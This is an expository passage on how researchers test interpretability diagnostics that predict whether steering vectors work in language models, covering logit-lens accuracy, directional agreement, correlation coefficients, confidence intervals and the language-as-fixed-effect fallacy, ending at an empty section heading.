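# Validating interpretability diagnostics on small, hand-picked sets of concepts

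## What an interpretability diagnostic is and how it is tested

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, whereas ordinary testing looks only at their outputs. An interpretability diagnostic is a quick measurement inside a network, meant to predict something that takes more work to measure. A typical diagnostic predicts whether researchers can push a language model towards a concept, such as a colour or a country, by changing the numbers it computes internally. To test a diagnostic, researchers often choose between five and thirty concepts, take both measurements for each, and report the correlation. From a high correlation on hand-picked concepts, researchers can't tell how well the diagnostic would work on other concepts, including those that matter for safety, such as deception, or in larger models.

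### Activations, directions and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one using a stack of layers. At every layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for each token, called the token's activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model that appears often in this literature, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token at each layer. Each layer computes an output from this list and adds it to the list, so the list is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream.

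A list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space of 2,304 dimensions, and many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in that space, so that the further the activations lie along it, the more strongly the concept is present. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

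Several tools build on the idea. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a concept. A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations while the model runs, to change its behaviour. They usually compute it by averaging the activations over prompts that express the concept and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Researchers call these entries features and label each one by looking at the text that activates it most.

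The logit lens needs no training. The model's output layer normally converts the final activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the logit lens applies it to an earlier layer's activations instead. The result is only roughly what the model would predict if it stopped there, because earlier layers may encode information differently from the final layer.

### Diagnostic, criterion and validity coefficient

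Steering works for some concepts and layers and fails for others, and finding out which by trial is slow. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) proposed predicting the outcome with the logit lens, which for a 32-layer model takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try every layer. Billa wrote sets of prompts called concept families. The prompts in a family all express one concept, and each has a known one-token answer, such as "France" for "Paris is the capital of". The diagnostic is logit-lens accuracy (A_lin), the share of prompts for which the logit lens at a given layer already ranks the correct token first. The criterion is the outcome that a diagnostic should predict, which takes more compute to measure. Here it is the rise in a target token's probability after Billa adds the steering vector.

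Other studies use different diagnostics and criteria. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) used a signal-to-noise ratio as one of their diagnostics. This is the squared distance between the average activations of two groups of examples, divided by the spread within the groups. Their criterion was the slope of the model's preference for the desired answer against steering strength. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the criterion was how often a model detects a concept that the researchers have injected into its activations, rather than steering success. A single-number diagnostic, the position of the concept's vector along one direction, accounted for 31% of the variation in detection rates between concepts, and a regression on 4,500 internal features accounted for 62%.

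Not every sign of a concept inside a model will do as a diagnostic. Billa's trained probes classified concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect. With 2,304 dimensions, a probe can nearly always find something that separates two groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes more generally between information that is present in a network and information that later computation uses. Only a comparison with the criterion can show whether a diagnostic detects the kind of information that matters for the purpose.

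The correlation between diagnostic and criterion across the things tested is the validity coefficient. The invented numbers below show how one arises.

| Concept | Diagnostic (A_lin) | Criterion (rise in target probability) | Rank on diagnostic | Rank on criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb tense | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Compass point | 0.10 | 0.02 | 2 | 3 |
| Colour | 0.20 | 0.01 | 3 | 2 |
| Season | 0.30 | 0.06 | 4 | 5 |
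| Currency | 0.40 | 0.05 | 5 | 4 |
| Country | 0.50 | 0.40 | 6 | 6 |

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely the six points follow a straight line. For each concept, take the distance of each score from its column's average (0.25 for the diagnostic, 0.09 for the criterion), multiply the two distances, and add up the products. Dividing by a measure of the spread in both columns puts the result between −1 and +1:

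r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = 0.107 / √(0.175 × 0.118) = 0.74

Spearman's correlation, ρ, ignores the sizes of the scores and compares only the rankings. If d is the difference between a concept's two ranks, n is the number of concepts and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 24/210 = 0.89

Four of the six concepts are one place apart in the two rankings, and the other two have the same rank in both. If steering had raised the probability for "country" by 0.10 instead of 0.40, the ranking would stay the same, so ρ would still be 0.89. But changing that one concept would raise r to 0.91, because the points would lie nearer to a line. Real data show similar gaps between the two correlations. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested several diagnostics, including intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the differences between examples occupy. In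 the model Qwen 3 14B, it had a Pearson correlation of 0.21 with steerability and a Spearman correlation of −0.08. The two correlations were closer for their signal-to-noise ratio in the same model, at 0.77 (Pearson) and 0.68 (Spearman).

A diagnostic can rank concepts nearly perfectly by either coefficient and still be a poor guide to whether a particular concept is worth steering. Billa advises against steering when peak A_lin is below 0.05 and calls it likely viable above 0.1. In the toy table, "colour" is well above 0.1, yet steering raises the probability of the target token by only one percentage point.

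### What one point in the correlation stands for

Each point in the toy table is a concept, but it could also be a layer, a prompt or a model. This choice, called the unit of analysis, determines what the correlation can be used for.

Billa computed one set of Spearman correlations over the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, separately for each of five concepts, and got values from 0.72 to 0.87. These values help someone who has already chosen a concept to choose a layer. Learning which concepts can be steered requires a correlation across concepts, with one data point for each, as in Billa's later comparison of 24 families. This correlation can be much weaker than the ones across layers. When Billa compared steerability across the original concepts, which differed in their prompt formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18, indistinguishable from zero.

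Logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering both tend to grow towards the end of the network, so they would correlate over layers even if they had nothing else in common. After Billa controlled for depth, four of the five concepts still showed a clear relation between the two. The exception was geography, which had a Pearson correlation of 0.37. A correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 7% of the time.

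A third design tests one concept across several models, with each model supplying one data point. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) does this for the tendency to capitulate in three models. In the models whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710, removing the capitulation direction from the activations changed nothing, although even the weaker probe had done better than chance. In the model whose probe scored 0.778, removal cut the rate of flips by 4.8 percentage points. Removal thus had an effect only where the probe scored highest, as one would hope, but the paper rightly declines to derive a threshold from three models. Studies of other questions have used more models. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) covers 25, in which the share of grammar tests with a successful probe ranged from 13.4% to 94.0%, and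 model size was the best predictor of that share. Such a result helps in choosing a model but not in predicting which concepts within that model will respond to steering.

Researchers often pool units to get more points, which makes the result harder to interpret. Billa's pooled correlation of 0.78 is over 130 points, but these come from only five concepts, each measured at 26 layers. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which cites these results, distinguishes the pooled correlation from the one over concepts. Another remedy is to report both kinds. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) gives the median of 21 within-model correlations, each over nine languages, and a pooled correlation over all 189 points. Bhattarai and Alhanai, whose points are pairs of a dataset and a layer, recomputed their correlations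 controlling for each in turn. Intrinsic dimension kept a Pearson correlation of 0.33 when they controlled for the dataset but only 0.07 when they controlled for the layer, so it had mostly been tracking depth.

### Three inferences from one coefficient

Suppose a diagnostic has a high validity coefficient across a couple of dozen concepts in one small model. The most modest conclusion is that it will also work on more concepts of the same sort. If the tested families included hot and cold, or big and small, this conclusion would reasonably extend to a pair like rich and poor, with the same diagnostic, criterion and style of prompt, and a one-token answer. How well the result supports this conclusion depends on how many concepts the researchers tested and how they chose them.

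The result is harder to extend to safety-critical concepts, those whose detection or control matters for preventing harm. Deception and power-seeking have no single correct next token, so logit-lens accuracy cannot apply to them as it stands. Billa suggests substitutes, such as the total probability of all the tokens that fit a concept, but leaves systematic testing of them to future work. Each substitute is a new diagnostic, so its validity coefficient has to be measured separately. The criterion changes as well, since deception may unfold over a long exchange and people may disagree about whether it occurred.

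The conclusion that the diagnostic works in larger models can mean either that repeating both measurements in a larger model will give a similar correlation, or that scores from the small model predict which concepts can be steered in the large one. The second would save more money, but it requires the two models to be similar in which concepts they make accessible. Barez and colleagues warn that an intervention that works in one model may fail in another. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranks adjectives by how much they change a model's responses when they appear in the prompt, and the rankings for phi-3 and llama-3-70b correlate at only 0.12. This kind of steering changes the prompt rather than the activations, but the result shows that a ranking from one model may be a poor guide to another. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025)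 deliberately starts from an easy case, where success is close to the least one could expect, by studying one simple component in models that share an architecture and training data and differ in random seed or size.

Each of these inferences can fail independently, but an auditor who uses a diagnostic from a small model to look for deception in a large one needs all of them to hold.

### The comparison with mental testing

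Psychometrics, the science of mental tests, has long dealt with tests that researchers validate on one group and then use on another. An employer might give a test to its staff, correlate the scores with job performance, and then use the test to select among applicants. Because the employer already screened out weak candidates, the staff's scores vary less than the applicants' scores, and this range restriction distorts the correlation. Psychometricians have methods for dealing with this distortion, and for estimating how much a score depends on facets, which are conditions that could have been different, such as the wording of the questions.

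In this comparison, a concept corresponds to a person, the diagnostic to the test score, and the criterion to job performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), on benchmarks for language models, also uses the testing term "predictive validity" for how well a test predicts future performance. A correlation is only part of the case for a test. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the testing profession's standards treat validity as an argument about what scores mean, and that relations with other variables are one of five sources of evidence for it. Another source is content, which concerns whether the items sample the whole domain that the test claims to cover. For a diagnostic, the corresponding worry is that the list of concepts leaves out the difficult ones.

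Other studies give questionnaires to the model itself. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) describes giving one to 206 models. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established human tests of sexism, racism and morality, and compared the scores with behaviour in tasks such as writing reference letters. The scores did not match the behaviour, and the correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so the tests' validation on people did not carry over to these models.

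An employer can list its applicants and draw a random sample, but nobody can list the concepts in a language model, and even counting them is partly a matter of judgment. Billa's geography family mixes capitals, continents and languages, which another researcher might treat as three concepts. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts for which people have no words. Concepts also overlap in a way that applicants mostly do not. Big and small are closely related to heavy and light, so testing both pairs provides less evidence than testing two unrelated concepts. The researcher also writes the prompts that make up each concept family, rather than drawing them from an existing population.

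The standard formulas for generalizing a correlation from a sample to a population assume that the sample was drawn from a defined population by a known process. Researchers can meet these assumptions by narrowing the claim to concepts they can list and then sampling from that list at random. For instance, they could list all pairs of English opposites in which each word is a single token in a given model's vocabulary, but no comparable list exists for forms of deception.

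## Correlations measured over chosen concepts

Billa studied which concepts respond to steering using 25 word pairs, roughly a list of single-token opposites such as "hot" and "cold". The rank correlation between a pair's peak logit-lens accuracy and the effect of steering was 0.86 to 0.91 on five models. Billa also published both scores for each pair on Gemma-2-2B, so readers can see which concepts support the correlation and which weaken it.

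### How Billa scored the word pairs

Each pair defines a concept family with two possible answers, for instance "Europe" and "Asia". Four sentence templates, filled with about 22 items per answer, give roughly 88 prompts for each answer. At layer ℓ, the diagnostic is

A_lin(ℓ) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ argmaxᵥ (W_U · LayerNorm(h_ℓ,ᵢ))ᵥ = tᵢ ]

Here N is the number of prompts, h_ℓ,ᵢ is the list of activations at layer ℓ for prompt i, and tᵢ is the correct next token. LayerNorm rescales the activations, as the model does just before its output layer, and the matrix W_U turns them into a score for every token v in the vocabulary. The square bracket is 1 if the correct token has the highest score and 0 otherwise. A family's score is its highest A_lin at any layer. For continents, the logit lens ranked the correct token first for 74 of the 180 prompts at the best layer, which gives a score of 0.411.

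Billa steered the model toward one of the two answers, the target, using the difference between the two answers' average activations as the steering vector. Billa added this vector at one layer while the model processed the non-target prompts, and measured how much the target's probability rose. The criterion is the largest rise at any layer. The prompts that received the vector were also used to compute it, and both scores come from the same prompts, so a template that happens to suit the model could raise both scores.

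On Gemma-2-2B, 24 of the 25 families have a steering score, and on each of the other models 23 do. Some answers take more than one token in some vocabularies, as "mammal" and "inedible" do on Pythia-2.8B, and the method can't handle those. Seven of the Gemma families show the range of results:

| Family | Answers | Prompts | Peak A_lin | Largest rise in target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | he / she | 192 | 0.495 | 0.151 |
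| Plant | plant / animal | 176 | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Continent | Europe / Asia | 180 | 0.411 | 0.198 |
| Parity | even / odd | 294 | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| Phase | solid / liquid | 176 | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| Danger | dangerous / safe | 176 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Natural | natural / artificial | 176 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

For gender, Billa's main text reports a rise of only 0.012 and counts the family as a failure of the diagnostic. It attributes the small rise to the model already giving "she" a probability of about 0.4, which leaves less room for an increase. The table above uses the appendix value, 0.151, which is the third largest of the 24. That value also fits the published correlation of 0.86, since recalculating from the appendix gives 0.85, which matches up to rounding. Using 0.012 for gender would give 0.77.

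### Where the agreement comes from

The diagnostic is good at ruling concepts out. Billa advises against steering when peak A_lin is below 0.05, and in all eight Gemma families below that level, the target's probability rose by less than one percentage point. A high score is less informative. Billa calls steering likely viable above 0.1, but five of the twelve families in that range gained less than four percentage points, including the one with the second-highest score (plant).

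Danger is the only family in the set with an obvious link to safety, and its results are at or near zero on both measures. The logit lens did not rank the correct word first at any layer for any of the 176 prompts, and steering raised the target's probability by only 0.1 percentage points. The family therefore supports the correlation only because both results were negligible. Even a strong result would have concerned whether the model completes a sentence with "dangerous" or "safe", which is very different from whether it behaves dangerously.

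The zero also does not show that the model lacks an internal representation of danger. In Billa's framework, a concept with low A_lin may be absent from the activations, in which case no steering method will work, or present in a form the output layer cannot read. Billa distinguishes these cases by training a small nonlinear network to correct the activations before the output layer reads them. For the older geography family, this network reached an accuracy of 1.00, while the logit lens peaked at 0.28. Billa suggests that other methods, such as amplifying a sparse autoencoder's features, might steer concepts that are present but unreadable by the output layer.

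Half of the Gemma families have a peak below 0.1, and none of these gained more than 2.4 percentage points. Billa acknowledges that such families produce a floor effect, since a concept near zero on the diagnostic will trivially be near zero on the criterion, and recomputed the correlations without them. The number of families is in brackets:

| Model | All families | A_lin above 0.05 | A_lin above 0.1 |
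|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.86 (23) | 0.50 (10) | 0.50 (9) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 (24) | 0.68 (16) | 0.52 (12) |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.86 (23) | 0.86 (14) | 0.93 (10) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.90 (23) | 0.90 (15) | 0.86 (13) |
| Llama-8B | 0.91 (23) | 0.83 (18) | 0.84 (14) |

Before the cut, all five models have nearly the same correlation. Afterwards, two have correlations of about 0.5 and the other three range from 0.84 to 0.93. Billa attributes the split to model size and to small models having fewer families left. Neither explanation fits Qwen-1.5B, the smallest of the five, which has only ten families left but the highest correlation.

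On Gemma, much of the drop comes from two families, plant and parity. Without them, the correlation over the ten remaining families above 0.1 would be 0.78 instead of 0.52. If Billa had happened to leave out those two word pairs, the diagnostic would have looked much better among the concepts that are not obviously hopeless, which are the ones for which a user most needs it. Separately, in every study of this kind, a correlation over so few points can move by chance and is affected by the spread of the scores.

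### The case for small, controlled sets

Billa chose a small set of uniform concepts for a reason. The five original families (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word transformations and analogies) differ not only in prompt format and number of answers but also in how many prompts define the steering vector. The target for arithmetic, "9", was the answer to 74 prompts, while the target for analogies, "dark", was the answer to three. An average over three prompts is noisy, so steering may fail for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model represents the concept. The correlation of 0.18 across these families has a p-value of 0.54, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as strong about half the time. (For five points the p-value would be about 0.77. A value of 0.54 fits about 14 points, so Billa probably divided the families more finely.)

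The new families remove these differences, and the correlation rises to 0.86 or more. But the new set also has more concepts, different ones, and many that score zero, so the rise cannot be attributed to removing confounds alone. Adding three of the original families back to the 24 leaves the correlation on Gemma at 0.86, but this is only weakly reassuring because three points out of 27 have little influence on it.

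Someone who wants to steer a new concept will often have prompts of mixed format and unequal numbers of examples. The controlled result shows how well the diagnostic can work under good conditions, but the 0.18 is a warning that it may work less well with ordinary data like this.

Another reason to use few concepts is that they can be labeled exactly. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied four: a sentence's voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject domain. They generated 382,459 training sentences from a grammar, so they knew the correct value of each concept in every sentence and could control how often particular values occurred together. Real text would have needed human labelers, who make mistakes and disagree.

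Mueller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B and the smaller Pythia-70M. By standard correlational measures, most features responded to a single concept, which suggests that steering with a feature should change only that concept. To test this, they steered with the feature that correlated best with each concept value, such as "past tense" or "science", and divided the change in the intended value by the sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts. On Gemma, the average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.67, depending on the autoencoder and training data. A ratio of 0.25 means that the side effects together are four times the intended effect, but they are spread over seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect is still smaller than the intended one.

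Mueller and colleagues defend their choice by arguing that a small set with perfect labels helps to explain why and under what conditions steering fails, while larger benchmarks are better for finding out how often it fails. They accept that more concepts would strengthen their conclusions. The defence works well for their main result, because a few clear counterexamples are enough to show that a good correlational score does not guarantee selective steering. It is weaker for a validity coefficient. A correlation of 0.86 is useful to someone with a new concept only if the diagnostic usually ranks concepts correctly. Any estimate of how often it does so depends heavily on the number of concepts tested and how researchers chose them.

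The validity coefficient also depends on whether the measure of success accounts for side effects. Billa measured how much steering with each family's vector changed the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, then divided the rise in the target's probability by that change to measure efficiency. On three models, peak A_lin correlated with efficiency at 0.63 to 0.65, compared with 0.86 to 0.90 for the rise alone.

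### Whether the mechanism justifies extrapolation

A known mechanism can make a small sample more persuasive. An engineer who understands why a beam bends does not need to test a random sample of all beams. Billa offers a mechanism of this kind. Let C stand for the model's final rescaling step and output layer together, h for the activations and d for the steering vector. If C is roughly linear, then

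C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d)

Steering adds C(d), a fixed list of token scores, to the scores the model would otherwise have produced. If the target token ranks high in that list, its probability goes up. The logit lens applies the same output layer to the activations, so its accuracy should be high for concepts that the output layer can decode and that steering can therefore change. The target ranks third in C(d) out of about 256,000 tokens for continents and first for phase, which explains why steering worked well for phase despite a modest A_lin of 0.210.

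Parity is a hard test of this argument, because its A_lin is higher than that of phase but steering raised the target's probability by only 0.006. The mechanism accounts for the failure: in Billa's appendix, the target ranks 15,198th in C(d). The steering vector is also short, at 13.9 units compared with 117.2 for phase, so the average activations for even and odd numbers hardly differ. (Billa's figures for parity vary. The main text has a rank of 13,440 and a rise of 0.003, and the introduction uses parity as an example of a concept with low A_lin, at 0.02.)

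A model that barely separates even from odd could still reach an A_lin of 0.265 by favouring one answer. In a family with equal numbers of prompts for each answer, a model that always says "even" scores 0.5. No family on Gemma scored above 0.5, so we can't tell from a single score per family whether the model distinguishes the answers or just favours one. Reporting A_lin for each answer separately would settle this.

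The test therefore supports the mechanism but not the diagnostic. Anyone extrapolating from the mechanism would do better to compute C(d) directly, which requires only the two sets of prompts and no trial steering. Across all families, however, the target's score in C(d) predicts the effect of steering less well than A_lin does, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.84 on three models. Billa attributes this to A_lin reflecting how the concept as a whole is organized in the output space. Another possibility is that A_lin partly tracks how well the model does the task. For the original families, A_lin was between 0.47 and 0.95 on prompts that the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 on the others. If so, the model's ordinary accuracy, which can be measured without examining its internals, might predict the effect of steering about as well.

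The approximation also ignores every layer between the point of steering and the output. This matters little on Gemma, where steering worked best in the last few layers. In a demonstration with prompts about London, adding a "Paris" vector at layer 22 of Gemma made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France", while the same procedure at layer 13 changed nothing. But steering at middle layers works for some behaviours, including refusal in Billa's demonstration, and the later layers can then substantially change what the vector adds. The mechanism thus supports extrapolation to other concepts that have a one-token answer and respond to steering near the output, but it gives little basis for extrapolating to behaviours with no such answer.

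### Directional agreement over 36 behaviours

Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested diagnostics that do not need a correct answer. The units of analysis are 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. Some concern safety, such as survival instinct, wealth-seeking and willingness to use social engineering, and others are harmless, such as an interest in music. All the results come from steering one model, Llama 2-7B-Chat, at layer 13.

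For each question, Braun appended either the answer that matches the behaviour or the one that does not, recorded the activations at that answer, and subtracted the second list from the first. Averaging these differences, Δᵢ, over 250 questions gives the steering vector, s. Directional agreement measures how well the individual differences line up with their average:

agreement = (1/n) Σᵢ (Δᵢ · s) / (‖Δᵢ‖ ‖s‖)

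Each term is the cosine of the angle between one difference and the steering vector. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The other diagnostic, separability, places all the activations along the line through the averages of the two groups, and divides the distance between the averages by the spread within the groups:

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √[½(v₊ + v₋)]

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the matching and non-matching groups along this line, and v₊ and v₋ are their variances. The criterion comes from 500 other questions, so unlike Billa, Braun steered on prompts that had not helped to build the vector. It is the change in the gap between the scores of the matching and non-matching answers. Braun also counted how often steering moved this gap the wrong way, and ranked the behaviours by how steeply it grew with steering strength.

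Both diagnostics had statistically significant Spearman correlations with all three measures of steering. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, lists the average agreement for groups of six behaviours. From the most to the least steerable group, the averages are 0.48, 0.42, 0.34, 0.29, 0.26 and 0.19. They decline steadily, but averages over six behaviours don't show exceptions to the trend.

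The thesis's appendix reports a related measure, convergence, for individual behaviours. Convergence is how closely steering vectors computed from part of the training data match the vector computed from all of it. With the standard prompts, it has a rank correlation of 0.74 with steerability. But the behaviours ranked 29th and 32nd out of 36 for steerability have convergence scores of 0.87 and 0.90, within the range of the top six (0.84 to 0.91), so a user relying on convergence would have expected both to steer well.

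The thesis's measures also overlap more than their number suggests, since agreement and separability correlate. Braun reports that individual differences are about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours and more than four times as long for the least steerable ones, but this follows almost directly from agreement. The steering vector s is the average of the differences, so its length equals the average of ‖Δᵢ‖ cos(Δᵢ, s). If the differences have similar lengths, the ratio of their length to that of s is close to 1 divided by the average cosine. For average cosines of 0.48 and 0.19, that gives 2.1 and 5.3.

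Braun's comparison of seven prompt styles shows a more serious dependence on how the researcher sets up the measurement. One style begins each question with an instruction to show the behaviour or its opposite, and the activations are recorded before the model answers. The differences then agree closely, with convergence of at least 0.96 for all 36 behaviours, probably because all the questions in a set share the same two instructions. Yet steering was weaker on average, with an effect of 0.91 compared with 1.30 for the standard style, although the share of questions that moved the wrong way fell slightly, from 33% to 29%. With the instruction style, convergence no longer separates steerable behaviours from unsteerable ones, so a threshold set with one style of prompt would be useless with another, even for the same behaviours in the same model.

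Braun took the 36 behaviours from a collection of 154, following the selection in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which had already shown that steering works for some of them and not for others. That makes them suitable for studying why steering fails, but they are not a random sample of the collection, let alone of behaviours in general. Braun expects the results to carry over to other methods that add a fixed vector, is unsure about more flexible methods, and calls for tests on more models and on open-ended text. Braun also notes that agreement may not cause steering to succeed, since both could occur because the model represents the behaviour along a single direction.

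### Two diagnostics that failed over nine concepts

Plausible diagnostics do not always produce high correlations, even over concepts the researchers chose. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) steered Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. They pushed tokens towards the experts that a concept's words normally use, rather than adding a vector. Religious words became 20 times as likely as when they pushed tokens towards random experts, words about money 6.3 times and words about law 2.4 times. The other six concepts, including medicine, food and emotion, did not respond reliably.

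Athmaram and colleagues tested whether this ordering arises because concepts are easier to steer when their words are distinctive, or when their words are rare. They measured distinctiveness by how much more similar a concept's word vectors are to each other than to those of other concepts. Distinctiveness and rarity each had a Pearson correlation of only 0.11 with the effect of steering. The researchers had recorded a prediction in advance that religion and astronomy would score as more distinctive than two deliberately generic concepts, "object" and "action". The generic concepts scored higher instead, which suggests that the measure did not capture what the researchers meant by distinctiveness.

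The experiment is also relevant to Billa's criterion, a rise in the probability of the next token. In a separate test, Athmaram and colleagues made words about money 3.6 times as likely as with random experts, but the share of such words in the text the model then wrote stayed near 1%. A diagnostic that predicts next-token probabilities well may therefore fail to predict what the model writes. The two correlations of 0.11 count against both explanations, but nine concepts are too few to rule out a moderately strong relation.

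## How uncertain a correlation over a few concepts is

Athmaram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 over nine concepts, but the true correlation could plausibly lie between −0.60 and 0.72. That range is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeatedly drew nine new concepts and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation. High correlations over small sets can also have wide intervals. Researchers usually compute these intervals with a transformation devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher.

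### Three intervals worked out

A correlation can't exceed 1, so chance can lower a true correlation of 0.90 much further than it can raise it. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale near −1 and +1, which makes the error roughly symmetrical:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

On this scale the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of concepts. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of z. The formula r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1) converts its two ends back into correlations.

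For a Pearson correlation of 0.90 over five concepts, z = ½ ln(1.90/0.10) = 1.47 and the standard error is 1/√2 = 0.71. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.09 to 2.86, which converts to correlations from 0.09 to 0.99. The result is therefore consistent with both a practically useless diagnostic and one that could almost replace the steering experiment.

Spearman correlations have a slightly larger standard error, √[1.06/(n − 3)]. The table applies this formula to two of Billa's results on Gemma-2-2B, one for all the word pairs and one for those with a peak A_lin above 0.1.

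| Result | z | Standard error | 95% interval for z | 95% interval for the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson 0.90, 5 concepts | 1.47 | 0.71 | 0.09 to 2.86 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| Spearman 0.86, 24 families | 1.29 | 0.22 | 0.85 to 1.73 | 0.69 to 0.94 |
| Spearman 0.52, 12 families | 0.58 | 0.34 | −0.10 to 1.25 | −0.10 to 0.85 |

The result for all 24 families holds up fairly well, since even the lower end of the first Gemma interval, 0.69, is a strong correlation. The result for the 12 higher-scoring families could reflect no correlation, or one about as strong as in the full set. Billa would need about 110 families to raise the lower end of the first Gemma interval to 0.80.

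These formulas are approximations. The Pearson version assumes that both scores roughly follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when many concepts score near zero. When a rank correlation is high, some statisticians use a larger standard error, which would widen the interval for the 24 families to 0.66–0.95.

### Near-duplicates add little evidence

The intervals also assume that the concepts are independent, so that one concept's scores say nothing about another's. Related concepts break this assumption. Suppose that the concepts fall into groups of m, and that within a group the diagnostic scores correlate at a and the criterion scores at b. A rough formula for the effective number of concepts is then

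n_eff = n / [1 + (m − 1)ab]

If 24 families formed eight groups of three, with a and b both 0.8, they would count as about 24/2.28 = 10.5 independent families, and the interval around 0.86 would run from 0.51 to 0.97.

Billa does not estimate a or b, but the published scores suggest some duplication. Eight of the 24 Gemma families concern simple physical properties: hot/cold, wet/dry, heavy/light, big/small, fast/slow, hard/soft, loud/quiet and round/flat. All eight have a peak A_lin of at most 0.108, and steering raised the target's probability by at most 2.4 percentage points in each. Replacing the eight with one point at their average scores leaves 17 points. The correlation recalculated from the published scores then falls from 0.85 to 0.79, with an interval from 0.49 to 0.92. Another researcher might reasonably keep loud/quiet separate or add sweet/sour to the group, which would change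 the result somewhat.

Duplication is worse when the points are layers, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and usually similar scores. In Billa's pooled correlation over 130 points, A_lin was zero for all five concepts at layers 0 to 15, so at least 80 of the points have the same diagnostic score. A confidence interval calculated as if all 130 points were independent would be far too narrow.

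### Clark's argument about words

Even if the concepts were independent, the interval would only describe the uncertainty from drawing them at random from a population. Billa did not draw the word pairs from a list, so the interval has no defined population to apply to. The pairs that came to mind may have been easier or harder to steer than most. The interval doesn't include this uncertainty, and a larger hand-picked set would not remove it.

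Psychologists who study language have argued about a similar problem for decades. Herbert Clark's 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* made it widely known, although Coleman had raised it in 1964, as the blog post *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* points out. Suppose 20 people read ten nouns and ten verbs, and they read the nouns faster. If the researcher happened to choose easy nouns, most people would read them faster even if nouns in general had no advantage. Testing more people would then only make the false conclusion look more certain.

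*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, a brain-imaging paper, compares two possible titles for the same study. One is that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and the other is that it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would prefer the second title, but it requires evidence that the result extends beyond those six words. An analysis that treats the words as fixed supports conclusions only about those words. To generalize, the analysis has to treat them as random, meaning as a sample from a larger set, and account for the variation between words.

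Clark's solution combines two tests. One, F₁, compares the difference between nouns and verbs with the variation between people. The other, F₂, compares it with the variation between words. Clark's combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

In the experiment with 20 people and 20 words, F₁ and F₂ must each exceed about 4.4 to be significant at the 5% level. If F₁ is 9 and F₂ is 5, both are significant. But min F′ is 45/14 = 3.2, below the 4.1 needed for significance, so the result does not support a conclusion about new people and new words together.

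In simulations, Forster and Dickinson (*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, 1976) found that F₁ or F₂ alone can, in extreme cases, produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended. They also found that min F′ is too cautious when words differ little from one another. Many researchers later required only that both F₁ and F₂ be significant. Raaijmakers, Schrijnemakers and Gremmen (*How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*, 1999) showed that this rule still produces too many positive results, as the example above suggests.

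In a test of a diagnostic, the models correspond to the readers and the concepts to the words. Billa tested five models on nearly the same word pairs, so the five correlations, which range from 0.86 to 0.91, are not independent confirmations. If the diagnostic happens to work better on those pairs than on others, it may do so in every model. Adding models or prompts per concept reduces other errors, but not the error from choosing these particular concepts.

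Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the argument from words to everything that researchers intend to generalize over, including tasks and research sites. Most psychologists treat participants as a random sample, but not these other conditions. Yarkoni argues that this omission can greatly increase false positives and lead to broad claims that the statistics do not support.

### The case for fixed sets

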